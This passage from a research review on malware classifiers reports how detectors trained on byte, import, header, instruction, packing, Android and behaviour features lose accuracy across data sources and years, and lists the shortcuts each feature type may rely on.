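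The packing experiments suggest why the gain can be so small. A classifier was trained on eight packers, each a separate environment in which it had to separate malware from goodware by something other than the packer. It still flagged 83% of the goodware packed with a ninth. Training on several past years may prepare a detector no better for a year in which both the malware and the developers' tools change.

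### Evidence by type of feature

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the score on the source distribution or the earliest test files. A dash means none of these studies tested the feature type separately. The figures come from different measures and test sets, so they can't be used to rank the rows.

| Feature type | Across sources | Across time | Known or likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
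| Byte n-grams, whole file | AUC 97.9% to 98.4% with 400,000 training files; 97.0% to 93.4% with 2 million | – | Microsoft's name |
| Import names | AUC 94.0% to 92.9% | Strings listed in early 2017, mostly imports and exports, still worked in late 2018 with retraining | Import tables that packers have changed |
| Header bytes | AUC 95.6% to 98.2%, but accuracy fell 11 points | – | Traces of build tools |
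| Raw bytes, MalConv | AUC 98.2% to 98.1% with 2 million training files | F1 0.99 to 0.52 when source and date both changed | Packing |
| Disassembled instructions | AUC 90.9% to 73.7% at best | – | Compiler habits |
| Traces of packing | Up to 83% of goodware flagged with an unfamiliar packer | – | Packed malware beside unpacked goodware |
| DREBIN's strings | F1 0.78 to 0.27 between app markets | A 2015 list worked until 2021 with monthly retraining | Links to an app store |
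| Android call graphs | F1 0.84 to 0.30 between app markets | Network's AUC 93% to 53%; F1 of 89% after training on all years | Traces of the app market |
| Behaviour traces | 93% to 17% of malware caught, sandbox to endpoint | Android network's AUC 92% to 64% | Programs installed in the sandbox |
| Similar code, AsmRAG | – | F1 0.968 to 0.951 over 18 months | Goodware from clean Windows installations |
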